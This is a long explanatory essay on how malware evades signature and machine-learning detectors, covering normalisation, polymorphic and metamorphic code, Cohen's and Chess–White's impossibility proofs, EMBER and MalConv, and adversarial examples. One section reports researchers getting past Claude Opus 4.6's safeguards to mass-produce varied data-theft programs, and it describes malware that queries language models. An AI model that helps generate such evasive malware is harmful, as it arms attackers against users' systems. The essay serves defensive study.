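The ideal *N* would give two programs the same form if and only if they did the same thing. The syntax tree in the table does not meet this standard, because multiplying by 1 changes the tree but not the total.

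Collapsing spaces reduces the 2^100 versions of the photograph script to one. But if the author can choose from a thousand names for each of ten variables, there are still about 10^30 versions, nearly as many as before. Standardising the names removes those too, so the author then has to change the program's structure to make new versions.

Collapsing spaces and removing comments before matching is worth doing even if an attacker can always find another edit, because many attackers make only easy ones. On 19 May 2000, two weeks after ILOVEYOU, a worm called NewLove appeared. It inserted spaces and random comment lines into its own code each time it infected a computer. Virus Bulletin called such tricks simple but effective. A scanner that collapsed spaces and removed comments would have undone both changes, however many copies the worm made. Encoding is harder to handle. MITRE's *File Content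 Rules* notes that simple signatures for raw content can't match content that is encoded or encrypted. Collapsing spaces won't help until the scanner has decoded that content.

### Reading the input as the target reads it

Spaces are not decoration in every language. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line determine which commands belong together:

```
for photo in photos:
    rename(photo)
    print("Done")
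```

With 300 photographs, this program prints "Done" 300 times. Without the spaces before the last line, it prints "Done" once, after renaming the last photograph. A normaliser that strips the spaces from the start of each line makes the two programs identical, although they do different things. Spacing matters less in JavaScript, but a line break directly after `return` ends the command there, so the program returns nothing. A space in the same place has no effect.

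The normaliser therefore has to follow the same rules as the program that will read the input. MySpace's filter treated a line break as the end of a word, but browsers didn't. Removing too much can be just as harmful. Older versions of Internet Explorer followed certain instructions inside HTML comments, which other browsers skipped, so a filter that deleted every comment before searching would have missed text that Internet Explorer used. Searching the page both with and without its comments avoids this but takes twice the work. If the target is a language model, spacing also affects how the text is divided into tokens, the units the model processes.

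When several programs interpret the same input, there may be no single correct way for a filter to read it. MySpace's visitors used different browsers, and the line break in Samy's code mattered only because some of those browsers tolerated it. To be safe, MySpace would have had to predict how each browser, including its bugs, would interpret a page.

The filter also has to check the same text that the target processes. Levy had recommended a rule for the mail server Postfix that searched for attachments ending in .vbs, but had to withdraw it the next day because it had no effect on the worm. Postfix could check only the message's headers, and the attachment's name was in separate headers. Dark Reading's *Zero Day Flaw Found in MySpace* describes a related problem that a researcher demonstrated in 2006. The researcher split JavaScript into fragments that would each pass a filter but became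 dangerous when combined after reaching the site. A filter that checked the finished page would at least have examined the combined code.

### Padding and idle instructions in compiled programs

A compiler ignores most of the spacing in source code. If someone doubles every space between the words of a C program and recompiles it with the same settings, the machine code normally stays the same. Extra line breaks can change the line numbers that the compiler records for debugging, but not the instructions.

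Compiled programs have other places for harmless changes. They usually contain unused bytes between their parts, which can hold any value, and more can be added. They can also contain instructions that do nothing, such as the single byte 90 on the Intel and AMD processors in most PCs. In an example from the Rutgers notes, `mov eax, 0` and `xor eax, eax` both set a storage location in the processor to zero. Their usual encodings are B8 00 00 00 00 and 31 C0, so a pattern for one won't match the other. A normaliser can't always treat them as equal, however, because `xor` also changes some status bits that a later instruction might check.

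In compiled code, an edit outside a pattern can change bytes inside it. A jump instruction usually records how many bytes away its destination is. Inserting a one-byte idle instruction between the jump and its destination increases that distance by one, so a pattern that includes the jump no longer matches. Analysts therefore often replace these distances with wildcards in their patterns.

To normalise machine code, a scanner has to find where each instruction begins, which is harder than finding the spaces in a line of text because instructions vary in length. It then has to decide which instructions have no effect. Suppose a program adds 1 to a number, and a variant adds 1, subtracts 1, adds 2 and subtracts 1. If the normaliser deletes the first two steps because they cancel out, it is left with "add 2, subtract 1", which does not match the original. If it deletes the last three steps,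 which also cancel out, it is left with "add 1", which matches. Adding up all four steps would give the right answer here, but the normaliser would need a similar rule for every other kind of calculation that can cancel itself out.

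## Programs that rewrite themselves, and what can be proved about recognising them

Someone who edits malware by hand makes one variant at a time, but a virus can change its own code each time it copies itself, so every infected computer holds a different version. NewLove did this with spaces and comments in 2000, but Cohen had published a more general method in 1984.

Cohen's "evolutionary virus", EV, copies its own text one statement at a time. After each statement it draws a random bit, and if the bit is 1, it inserts a random statement such as `a = b + c;`. The virus still works as long as the inserted statements finish running and don't overwrite anything it uses.

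A signature that spans two statements fails as soon as EV inserts something between them, but one that lies within a single statement still matches because EV never alters the original statements. A scanner could also remove most of what EV adds by deleting every assignment whose result the program never uses, as compilers routinely do to make programs faster.

Another problem is that EV grows with each generation. On average, it adds one statement for every two it copies, and the next copy inherits the additions. A virus of 100 statements would have about 150 in the next generation and nearly 5,800 after ten. To remain practical over many generations, a program using this method would have to remove old filler as well as add new filler.

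### Encrypted bodies and constant decryptors

Virus authors at first found it easier to hide their code's statements than to pad them. An encrypted virus has a scrambled body and a short decryptor, which restores the body when the program starts. Each copy uses a new key, so the body's bytes differ between copies. The table shows the bytes of the word "rename" in plain form and after XOR (a bit-by-bit operation) with two different one-byte keys.

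| Key | Stored bytes | Each byte XORed with the next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 72 65 6e 61 6d 65 | 17 0b 0f 0c 08 |
| 05 | 77 60 6b 64 68 60 | 17 0b 0f 0c 08 |
| 2a | 58 4f 44 4b 47 4f | 17 0b 0f 0c 08 |

A signature for the plain word matches only the first row. But the processor has to run the decryptor before anything else, so the virus writer can't encrypt it. In early encrypted viruses, the decryptor was the same in every copy, so analysts used it as the signature.

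A scanner can also detect the virus by XORing each byte with its neighbour, as the last column shows. This cancels the key, so the scanner can search for the result without knowing which key the virus used. If the virus uses a longer repeating key, the scanner has to compare bytes that are further apart. A strong cipher defeats this method but does not hide the decryptor.

Decryptors have drawbacks as signatures. They are short, which raises the risk of chance matches, and unrelated programs can use the same one. An analyst therefore can't tell from a decryptor match which virus is in the file, or even whether the hidden part is malicious.

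### Changing the decryptor, and letting it run

Polymorphic code varies the decryptor as well as the key. An early example, the 1260 virus of 1990, added instructions with no effect to its decryptor and reordered the others, so no fixed string long enough to use as a signature occurred in every copy.

Even a small decryptor can have many versions. If three set-up steps can come in any order, and each of ten gaps holds either nothing or one of eight idle instructions, there are 6 × 9^10 versions, or about 21 billion. Analysts could write a small program to recognise each kind of decryptor, for example by checking that it used only certain instructions. But this took far longer than choosing a string of bytes, and they had to start again for each new virus.

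Antivirus companies found it better to run suspicious files in an emulator, a program that imitates a computer's processor and memory. The emulator has no access to the real disk, so the virus can't infect anything. As the file's instructions run one by one, the decryptor restores the virus's body in the emulated memory, where the scanner searches for it with an ordinary signature. All 21 billion decryptors restore the same body, so one signature covers them.

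This combines running a program with the older kind of matching. The scanner only has to run the program long enough for the constant part to appear, without judging what the program does.

A scanner can emulate each file only briefly. At a tenth of a second per file, emulating the 500,000 files in a Windows system folder would take nearly 14 hours. Scanners therefore stop early when a program doesn't behave like a decryptor, and attackers have responded with the same delays and checks that they use against sandboxes. Packed harmless programs also unpack themselves in memory, but the scanner compares the unpacked contents with signatures of known malware, so packing alone need not cause a false alarm.

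### Rewriting the whole body

Metamorphic code has no constant body for the emulator to uncover. Spinellis, a computer scientist, says it varies the whole virus by adding, removing, reordering and substituting instructions. His example is W32/Simile, a Windows virus from 2002.

Simile translated its own machine code into a simpler internal form, stripped out filler, and rearranged what was left. It then expanded the code with new filler and equivalent instructions and translated it back into machine code. This kept it from growing endlessly, as Cohen's EV did. However, the rewriting engine took up about 90% of the virus, and writing one required unusual skill.

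Another disadvantage of carrying the engine around is that any analyst with a copy of the virus can study it. The part that strips out filler is a kind of normaliser. The analyst also learns which substitutions the engine can make, and can write detection rules that allow for exactly those. Analysts would learn much less about an engine that stayed on the attacker's own computer.

### A language model as the rewriting engine

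A language model can serve as such an engine. The attacker doesn't have to write the model, and the malware never contains it. *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, 2026) measured how much one model's code varies when every version has to do the same job.

The researchers worked around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had it write a data-theft program in Lua, a small scripting language. Of the program's four parts, one found files of a given type, one encrypted them, one sent them to another computer, and one joined the other three. A second instance of the model wrote tests for the first three parts, and the first instance was given any errors to fix. An ordinary script tested the complete program by checking that the files arrived and decrypted to exactly the original bytes. Everything ran on an isolated machine with dummy files.

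The researchers produced 200 working programs. For 100, the prompt described only what the code should do. For the other 100, it also included an instruction to vary the methods used and a summary of the choices the model had made in earlier versions.

To compare two versions, the researchers removed comments and extra whitespace and built a syntax tree for each. They counted the fewest changes needed to turn one tree into the other and divided by the size of the larger tree, which gives a score from 0 for identical trees up to 1. They then ran a clustering program that groups files when at least three are close enough together and leaves the rest ungrouped.

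| Part of the program | Mean distance, function only | Mean distance, told to vary | Left ungrouped, told to vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding files | 0.35 | 0.38 | 93% |
| Encrypting | 0.38 | 0.43 | 88% |
| Sending | 0.24 | 0.26 | 2% |
| Joining the parts | 0.09 | 0.38 | 90% |

The model varied its code quite a lot without being told to. Telling it to do so made the most difference to the joining part, which had otherwise followed nearly the same template every time. The instruction also changed the choice of algorithm. Without it, 89 of the 100 encryption modules used the same general design, a Feistel network, but with it no two modules had the same architecture. Some of the variations were rather contrived, such as processing the stolen files in orders based on obscure number sequences.

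Hortea and colleagues conclude that this variety defeats clustering by structure in three of the four parts. This holds for the settings they used, but the percentages depend heavily on the maximum distance at which two versions count as similar. They chose that distance separately for each part, to get the most sharply separated groups. For the file-finding code it was 0.125, about a third of the average distance between two versions. A larger maximum would probably have put most versions in one group, which would be correct because they all belong to one family. It might also have grouped harmless scripts with them, but the study included none to test this.

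A working version cost $0.41 when the prompt described only the function and $0.73 when it required variety. These prices include a discount for repeated prompt text; without it, they are $0.44 and $1.16. They also seem to leave out the calls that wrote the tests, because the number of calls in the cost breakdown equals the number that generated code. The true costs are therefore probably somewhat higher, though still trivial for most criminals. Few versions needed much repair, since a run without errors took seven calls to the model and the averages were 7.5 and 7.9.

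Small models that run on an attacker's own computer did much worse. The researchers tested seven on the file-finding part alone. The largest, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), produced working code in 126 of 2,480 attempts, and the five smallest never did. This doesn't settle whether attackers need a commercial service, because the researchers did not test any of the far larger models available for download.

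Despite this variety, which Hortea and colleagues call "wide but shallow", one signature was enough to catch every version. They cut the code into short runs of consecutive words and symbols, discarded runs made up only of Lua's own vocabulary, and looked for runs that the versions shared. For the sending and joining parts, a single run matched all 100 versions in each set. The other two parts needed at most three rules to cover every version. The shared runs came from the places where modules connect, such as the command that loads the file traversal.lua, or the name and inputs of the function that sends data.

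However, the researchers' prompts largely determined those joins by fixing the function names and the order of the inputs, because the automatic tests depended on them. The result shows that a signature can still work when the rest of a program varies enormously, provided that something stays fixed, but not that models tend to leave such things fixed without instructions. The researchers expect that a program generated in one piece, with no joins, would be harder to catch. They scanned no harmless scripts, so the rule's false-positive rate is unknown.

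### Models in real attacks

The documented attacks are less impressive than the laboratory version. In November 2025, Google's threat analysts described PROMPTFLUX, a script meant to request new versions of its own code from Google's Gemini model. In the samples Google examined, the script's author had switched off the function that would have replaced the code, and the analysts saw no ability to compromise a victim's network.

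Hortea and colleagues cite a July 2025 report that LAMEHUG got further, with APT28, a Russian state hacking group, using it in an active campaign. LAMEHUG obtained commands from a language model while it was running, so a scanner that searched the file for those commands would not have found them. But the program had to contain the request it sent to the model, which gives an analyst something constant to look for, much as the decryptor did in early encrypted viruses.

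Other attackers use models before the attack rather than during it, so the file contains no request to a model. Hortea and colleagues also cite a March 2026 report by the security company Bitdefender, which found that a group called APT36 was generating malware with AI in bulk. This lowered the group's development costs and helped it evade detection. In the same month, the security company Gen Digital reported on the mass production of disposable loaders, the small programs that fetch and start the main malware. If an attacker uses each loader only once, a signature made from one loader protects other targets only if it describes something that later loaders share.

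### A program that does the opposite of what its detector predicts

Cohen proved in 1984 that no program, however clever, can examine every other program and tell without error which ones are viruses. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs.

Suppose somebody has written a detector, D, that takes the text of any program, always finishes, and returns "true" if the program is a virus and "false" if it isn't. Cohen described a program, CV, that contains D and runs it on CV's own text. If D returns "false", CV infects other programs. If D returns "true", CV does nothing.

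If D returns "true", CV infects nothing and is not a virus, so D is wrong. If D returns "false", CV infects other programs and is a virus, so D is also wrong. Neither answer is correct, so D can't exist.

Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* gives a proof that perfect virus detection is impossible, and the proof doesn't need a program containing its own detector. Evans takes any program P, redirects its changes to a temporary copy of the files so that P cannot infect anything real, and adds an infection step at the end. The combined program infects something only if P eventually finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any given program finishes or runs forever, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can do that. Similar arguments apply to nearly any behaviour one might want to detect, malicious or not.

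Strictly, these proofs concern idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle one could run a program until it either finished or repeated a state. But a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory already has 2^131,072 states, a number with more than 39,000 digits. (Evans puts it at 81 digits, which is a slip, but 81 would be hopeless too.)

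Cohen also proved that no procedure can always determine whether two variants of a virus are equivalent. He described a virus that produces two versions of itself, P1 and P2, that differ in only one line. Both versions run a procedure D that supposedly determines whether two programs are equivalent. If D finds P1 and P2 equivalent, P1 prints 1 and P2 prints 0, so they are not equivalent. If D finds them different, neither prints anything, so they do the same thing.

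The ideal normaliser *N* cannot exist. A scanner could use it to decide whether any two programs P1 and P2 were equivalent by checking whether *N*(P1) = *N*(P2), and Cohen proved that no procedure can decide this for every pair. Every real normaliser must therefore either produce different outputs for some equivalent programs or produce the same output for some programs that are not equivalent.

The result limits scanners less than it seems to. P1 and P2 differ in one line and contain the same infection routine, so one ordinary byte pattern would catch both. The defender wants to know whether a file belongs to a known family, and can often determine this without proving two programs equivalent.

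### A virus that defeats every error-free detector

Cohen's contradiction shows that every detector fails on some virus, but that virus may differ from one detector to the next. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000), by David Chess and Steve White of IBM, proves that there are also viruses that no detector can recognise perfectly, even if the defender already has a copy. Juan Tapiador, one of Hortea's co-authors, explains their construction in the 3OHA blog post *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024).

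Chess and White treated a virus as a set of programs, each of which can eventually produce all the others. Each copy of their virus, W, contains a subroutine that it applies to its own text when it runs. If the subroutine returns "true", the copy stops. If the subroutine returns "false", the copy replaces it with a random program and spreads. In the simplest copy, the subroutine always returns "false".

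Suppose an analyst studies W and writes a detector C for it. There is a program *s* that looks like W but has C as its subroutine. If C flags *s*, *s* stops without spreading, so it doesn't belong to W and C has raised a false alarm. If C passes *s*, *s* spreads, and C has missed a copy of W. The same argument works against any other detector, with that detector as the subroutine.

So there is a single virus that no detector can recognise without error, even when the analyst has a sample and knows exactly how it works.

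W is unlikely to produce C by chance, though. If C were 1,000 bytes long and W filled its subroutine with random bytes, the probability of producing C would be about 1 in 10^2408. An attacker could insert C deliberately, but would first need to obtain the detector, and would then have only one copy that the detector got wrong. Chess and White expected their result to have little immediate effect on practical virus detection, but virus writers took an interest. Ferrie and Ször (2001), in *Zmist Opportunities*, report that a few months after Chess and White presented their work in Florida, a Russian virus writer called Zombie published an article titled "Undetectable Virus Technology".

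### When perfect recognition is possible but slow

Spinellis looked at a more limited task, closer to what a scanner does. The virus is known, its length has a fixed limit, and the detector only has to decide whether a given file is one of its mutations. A detector can always answer this question in principle, but doing so may take far too long.

Searching for a fixed pattern is fast. Spinellis cites a standard method that takes at most *N* + *M* steps to search a file of *N* bytes for a pattern of *M* bytes. He proved that reliably recognising a mutating virus is NP-complete, which puts it in a large class of problems for which nobody has found a general polynomial-time method, meaning one whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. A polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem would yield one for all of them.

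One NP-complete problem is satisfiability. Given a formula whose variables can each be true or false, is there any combination that makes the whole formula true? Spinellis built a virus whose mutations work through the combinations. His small example uses the formula

(*x*₀ or *x*₁) and not *x*₀.

Each copy of the virus carries the copying routine *f*, a counter *c* whose binary digits give the values of the formula's variables, and a record *s* of whether any combination of values tried so far has made the formula true. To make the next copy, *f* evaluates the formula for the current *c*, updates *s* and adds 1 to *c*. The original virus has *s* = false and *c* = 0.

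| Counter in the parent | *x*₀ | *x*₁ | Formula | Next copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | false | false | false | (*f*, false, 1) |
| 1 | true | false | false | (*f*, false, 2) |
| 2 | false | true | true | (*f*, true, 3) |
| 3 | true | true | false | (*f*, true, 4) |

Once *s* becomes true it stays true, so the last copy is (*f*, true, 4). A detector that is given the original virus and asked whether (*f*, true, 4) is one of its mutations should answer yes, because the third combination makes the formula true. For a formula that no combination satisfies, such as "*x*₀ and not *x*₀", *s* would never become true and the correct answer would be no.

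A single answer from a perfect detector therefore settles whether a formula can be satisfied. A formula with two variables has only four combinations to check, but one with 100 variables has about 1.3 × 10^30. A detector that was both perfect and fast would have to get the answer without trying them all. It would solve every formula of this kind quickly, and therefore every other NP-complete problem too.

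Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported on their blog that OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. NP-completeness therefore no longer supports the stronger claim that perfect recognition needs exponential time. Whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time solutions, known as the P versus NP question, remains open.

### Detectors that may make mistakes

All these proofs concern detectors that never make a mistake, and the same viruses are much easier to detect if some errors are acceptable. Spinellis points out that a scanner could flag every file that contains his copying routine *f*, whatever the values of *s* and *c*. It would sometimes flag a combination that the virus could never produce, but users would probably accept those errors. The scanner would run in linear time, so a file twice as long would take about twice as long to scan.

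A false alarm here means flagging a file that contains a complete virus but has the wrong value in one field, and users would probably not object. The same approach works for Chess and White's W, if the scanner flags everything that has W's fixed outer part, including the program *s* that stops without spreading. It would also be reasonable to block Cohen's CV, even though CV does nothing once the detector has flagged it. These verdicts count as errors in the proofs, but they would do far less damage than a false alarm on a photograph program.

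In *Detecting Undetectable Metamorphic Viruses*, Venkatachalam and Stamp built and tested a metamorphic engine for which earlier work had proved that reliable static detection is NP-complete. Commercial scanners missed its output, but a statistical model fitted to examples recognised it.

Signatures become unreliable when the constant part of a virus is so short that harmless files contain it too. Spinellis asked whether metamorphic viruses could eventually reach that point, and noted that an 18-gigabyte disk full of music files would probably contain any given four-byte pattern. Random data of that size would contain about four chance matches on average, whereas an eight-byte pattern would have only about a one in a billion chance of appearing. A rewriting engine therefore only needs to break up the constant stretches until none is long enough to be distinctive. The scanner then has to combine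 several weak signs or look at behaviour.

Cohen argued that precise detection by behaviour is also impossible, because a virus may act only on certain inputs, and recognising those inputs in advance is as hard as recognising the virus. But a monitor that watches a running program doesn't need to predict its behaviour, because it can wait until the program tries to do something forbidden and then block it. Evans sees no theoretical reason why such a monitor could not be perfect, provided that somebody can define exactly what to forbid. That can be hard to define. A program that replaces the advertisements in web pages, for example, could be malware or an ad blocker that the owner installed on purpose.

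## How a learned malware detector works, and which edits can fool it

When a file contains no distinctive run of bytes, a scanner can still add up weak signs that it is malicious, such as an encrypted section or a function that malware often uses. Analysts decide how much each sign counts in the points-based scanners from the Rutgers notes, while a learned detector works this out from examples.

### From labelled files to a threshold

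Training starts with many files labelled harmless or malicious. For the EMBER2024 collection, Joyce and colleagues took the labels from the antivirus engines on VirusTotal. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products flagged it, and harmless if none did after a new scan at least 30 days after the first upload. They discarded the files in between. A detector trained on these labels partly learns to imitate existing antivirus products. Its test results also leave out the files those products disagreed about, which are probably the hardest.

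The next step is to turn each file into features, which are measured properties such as its size or the number of functions it imports. A training program then adjusts a decision rule until malicious files tend to get high scores and harmless files tend to get low ones.

A designer still has to choose the threshold, the score at which the product raises an alarm. To allow a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the designer could score 100,000 harmless files not used in training and set the threshold at the hundredth-highest score. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that designers often set the threshold conservatively to avoid false alarms, because harmless files are common.

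Joyce and colleagues' detector caught 94.48% of malicious files at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is a thousand times the rate that G DATA would tolerate in an antivirus product. Stricter settings are hard to measure because the test set contained only 303,000 harmless files. A rate of 0.001% corresponds to about three false alarms, and one more or fewer would change the estimated rate by a third.

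### Decision trees and 2,568 numbers

Version 3 of the EMBER features uses 2,568 numbers to describe a Windows program. The table shows some of these numbers for an invented file that Joyce and colleagues use as an example.

| What EMBER measures | Value for the invented file |
|---|---|
| File size | 8,782,336 bytes |
| How often each of the 256 byte values occurs | 67,647 times for the value 0 |
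| Readable pieces of text | 43,473, with an average length of 6.2 characters |
| Matches for 76 text patterns | 31 for "crypt", 1 for a Bitcoin wallet |
| Entropy of the main code section | 6.29 bits per byte |
| Data attached after the program itself | 95.6% of the file, with an entropy of 7.998 |
| Code-signing certificates | 2, at least one of them self-signed |
| Problems met while reading the file's structure (88 kinds) | an invalid relocation table, among others |

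Entropy measures how unpredictable the bytes are, up to a maximum of 8 bits per byte. A value of 7.998 is typical of compressed or encrypted data, which could be hidden malware or the contents of an ordinary installer. No single measurement is enough to identify malware, so the detector has to combine many.

Joyce and colleagues used decision trees to combine a file's features into a score. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the file is larger than a megabyte or whether the entropy of its code exceeds 7. Each path through the questions ends at a leaf, which holds a number. In a method called boosting, the training program builds one tree, finds where the scores are still wrong, and builds another to correct them. It built 500 trees this way, each with up to 64 leaves. A file reaches one leaf in each tree, and its score is the sum of the numbers in those leaves.

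Adding a space to the end of the invented file changes its hash completely but barely changes its EMBER numbers. The size of nearly nine million bytes rises by one, the count for the space character rises by one, and the entropy changes only many decimal places in. Unless one of these changes crosses a tree's cut-off, the file reaches the same 500 leaves and gets the same score.

Boosted trees remain competitive. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) compared four tree-based methods on an earlier version of the EMBER features and found that the boosted ones were the most reliable. The classifier released with EMBER in 2018 became a standard target for evasion research, though *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that it is much easier to evade than modern classifiers and commercial antivirus products.

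### A neural network that reads the bytes

Features like these take expert knowledge to design, and malware often breaks the format rules that a feature extractor relies on. Raff, Barker and colleagues therefore built MalConv, a neural network that learns its own features from a file's raw bytes (*Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, 2017).

MalConv reads only about the first two million bytes of a file and pads shorter files to that length, as *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) explains. The network replaces each byte with eight learned numbers, because byte values that are numerically close, such as 65 and 66, may be unrelated. It then divides the file into windows of 500 bytes and applies 128 filters to each window. Each filter is a learned pattern that responds strongly to bytes that resemble it. MalConv keeps only each filter's strongest response in the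 whole file, and the final layers turn these 128 numbers into a probability that the file is malware. In the version that *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) describes, the threshold for classifying a file as malware is 0.5.

Two million bytes make about 4,000 windows, of which at most 128, or roughly 3%, supply the numbers that determine the score. Raff and colleagues had a good reason for discarding the rest. When an attacker hides malicious code in an ordinary program, most of the file is harmless, and an average over all the windows would drown out the malicious part. Keeping the strongest response also means that it matters little where in the file a piece of code is. (It matters slightly, because the windows start at fixed positions. Inserting one byte near the beginning shifts the contents of every later window.)

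An older method used byte n-grams, short runs of bytes whose presence or absence served as features. Each n-gram works like a tiny signature, since changing one byte makes it disappear. After training on two million files, the n-gram model scored 91.6% on test files from the same source, slightly higher than MalConv's 90.9%. On files from a different source, the n-gram model scored only 82.6%, while MalConv scored 94.0%. The n-gram model had apparently learned more about the collection it was trained on than about malware in general.

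More recent raw-byte detectors use Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, according to *Bytes to Threats* (2026).

### A detector with three features

All these detectors fit one formula. The detector flags a file *x* when

*g*(*f*(*x*)) ≥ *t*,

where *f* turns the file into features, *g* turns the features into a score, and *t* is the threshold. With EMBER, people wrote *f* and training produced *g*. With MalConv, training produced both. The attacker looks for a behaviour-preserving edit *e* such that

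*g*(*f*(*e*(*x*))) < *t*.

In this invented example, a very simple detector uses the score 3*a* + 2*b* − 0.5*c* and a threshold of 3. The feature *a* is 1 if the file has an encrypted section, and *b* is 1 if it imports a function that reads the keyboard; otherwise each is 0. The feature *c* counts strings that are common in harmless programs, such as copyright notices and help texts.

| Version of a malicious file | *a* | *b* | *c* | Score | Result |
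|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | alarm |
| With extra spaces | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | alarm |
| With two more harmless strings | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | alarm |
| With three more harmless strings | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 | no alarm |
| With the encrypted section stored unencrypted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | no alarm |

The spaces have no effect because none of the three features measures them. Each harmless string takes half a point off the score, and the third one brings it below the threshold. The program never has to use these strings. Removing the encryption works even better against this detector, but it exposes the original bytes to any scanner that has a signature for them.

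Lowering the threshold to 2 would catch the version with three extra strings, but the attacker could get past the new threshold by adding two more. The lower threshold would also flag a harmless password manager with an encrypted section, no keyboard function and two common strings, because it would score exactly 2.

### How this compares with a signature

A signature fits the same formula. Its only feature is 1 if the pattern occurs in the file and 0 if it doesn't, and its threshold is 1. Nearly any edit to the bytes it matches breaks the pattern and takes the score from 1 to 0, so changing a single byte can be enough to evade it. A learned detector fails only if an edit moves the score far enough. In the three-feature detector, the malicious file starts one point above the threshold, and an edit has to overcome that whole margin.

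Both methods classify a program by a representation of it, not by its behaviour. If two files have the same features, they get the same verdict, even if one steals passwords and the other renames photographs. Much like the normaliser *N* in the earlier comparison of spaces and comments, the feature extractor *f* discards some differences between files, and the detector can't recover them.

The margin also lets a learned detector recognise files that nobody has seen before. Joyce and colleagues trained their detector on files from 52 weeks and got the 94.48% result by testing it on files from the following twelve. They conclude that it works well on new versions of known malware families but less well on entirely new families.

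The evidence for that last point is weaker than it looks. In a test with 2,709 malicious files from 75 families that were absent from the training set, the detector scored 0.899 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of malware detected with the share of alarms that are true. A similar detector scored 0.997 on the full test set. But the full test set had equal numbers of harmless and malicious files, while the test of new families included 303,000 harmless files. That difference would have caused some of the drop even with familiar families.

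An analyst can usually tell from a signature match which malware is in a file, but not from a learned detector's score of 0.99, as Karbab (2026) points out in *AsmRAG*. To address this, Karbab's system returns the most similar known malicious code along with the verdict.

### Evidence that an attacker can fake

A detector learns whatever features separate the malicious training files from the harmless ones, even if they have nothing to do with causing harm. Many researchers took their harmless examples from a clean installation of Windows. Raff and colleagues report that models trained on such a collection learned to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign", and did badly on harmless programs from other companies. They also warn that many models wrongly learn to treat "packed" as "malicious".

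*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) cites a similar case with PDF documents. One detector relied heavily on whether a document contained font objects, which is a poor indicator of whether it is dangerous. The researchers who attacked the detector noticed this only after the attack.

Adding more varied training files helps, but it can make a detector worse on other files. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, models did much worse on a collection called ERMDS, which differed statistically from their training files. Adding ERMDS to the training set made the models worse on another large collection, SOREL-20M.

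A correlation of this kind can be good evidence as long as nobody has a reason to fake the trait. Most programs with a long help text are harmless. But an attacker who knows or guesses that the detector treats a long help text as a sign of harmlessness can add one, or remove a trait that counts against the file. High accuracy on ordinary test files is weak evidence that the detector can resist such edits. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argues more generally that excellent test results don't show that a classifier has learned the concept behind the labels.

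### From spam filters to pictures of ostriches

Researchers first studied this problem in spam filters. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described filtering as a game in which the spammer looks for the least damaging set of changes that brings a message's score below the filter's threshold. Changing a feature helps only if the filter measures it. The spammer gives up if the changes would lose more than delivery would gain, for example because the email would no longer sell anything.

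Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer knew the filter exactly. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Learning*, then measured how well a less informed spammer could do. For *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, they trained two filters on messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Like the three-feature detector, each filter added up weights, but it had nearly 290,000 features, mostly words. Features more common in legitimate email had negative weights.

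Adding random dictionary words made spam look more like spam, because so many spammers already padded their messages that way. Words that were common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked far better. Fewer than 150 well-chosen words would get half of the blocked spam past either filter. If the spammer could send test messages and see which ones got through, 30 words were enough.

The more accurate filter missed 31% less spam than the other at the same false-positive rate, but it had the largest negative weights, so it was not safer in every respect. The feature that most strongly indicated a harmless message provided, by itself, 63% of the score reduction that a typical blocked message needed to pass the filter.

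These filters add up weights, so it is easy to see which words help a message evade them. Some researchers hoped that more complicated classifiers would be harder to attack. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) recount that one team's strongest attack on a nonlinear PDF detector worked for only 0.025% of malicious files. The attack was suited to simpler classifiers, but the team suspected that the detector's complexity had protected it.

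In 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues showed how to evade neural networks and other nonlinear classifiers in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. They calculated the gradient, which gives the effect on the score of a tiny change in each feature, and used it to lower the score in small steps. They demonstrated the attack on handwritten digits and on malicious PDFs, where an attacker can add content but can't feasibly remove any. They also argued that an attacker should aim well below the detection threshold, since the defender could easily undo a narrow success by adjusting the threshold.

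The term "adversarial examples" comes from image research published the same year. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wanted to understand what image classifiers had learned, not to evade a security product. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label, and easily found changes too small for a person to notice. After such changes, one network labelled a series of different pictures as ostriches.

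In a test on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel made a small network misclassify every image, while random noise of 0.1 caused no errors. As with the spam filters, the direction of the change mattered much more than its size. Some of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so an attacker may not need the exact classifier to prepare an attack.

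### Why a program is harder to alter than a picture

Once an attacker has calculated which pixel values would fool an image classifier, the attack is essentially finished, because any grid of values between 0 and 255 is a picture. With a malware detector, the attacker could calculate 2,568 EMBER feature values that score far below the threshold and still have no program that produces them. The attacker can't tell from these values which instructions to write, and many combinations of values match no working program.

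Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish between the feature space of lists of numbers and the problem space of actual files. They prove that an attack on the files can succeed only if some permitted combination of features gets past the detector. The existence of such a combination doesn't guarantee a successful attack, because the attacker may have no edit that produces it. It would if the attacker could make any permitted change to the features, which is possible with pixels but seldom with software.

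An edit to a program also tends to change features the attacker meant to leave alone, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. For example, a file with an encrypted section, no keyboard function and no harmless strings scores 3 on the three-feature detector. Adding one help text alone would lower the score to 2.5. But if the text comes with a help window that reads the keyboard, *b* becomes 1 and the score rises to 4.5.

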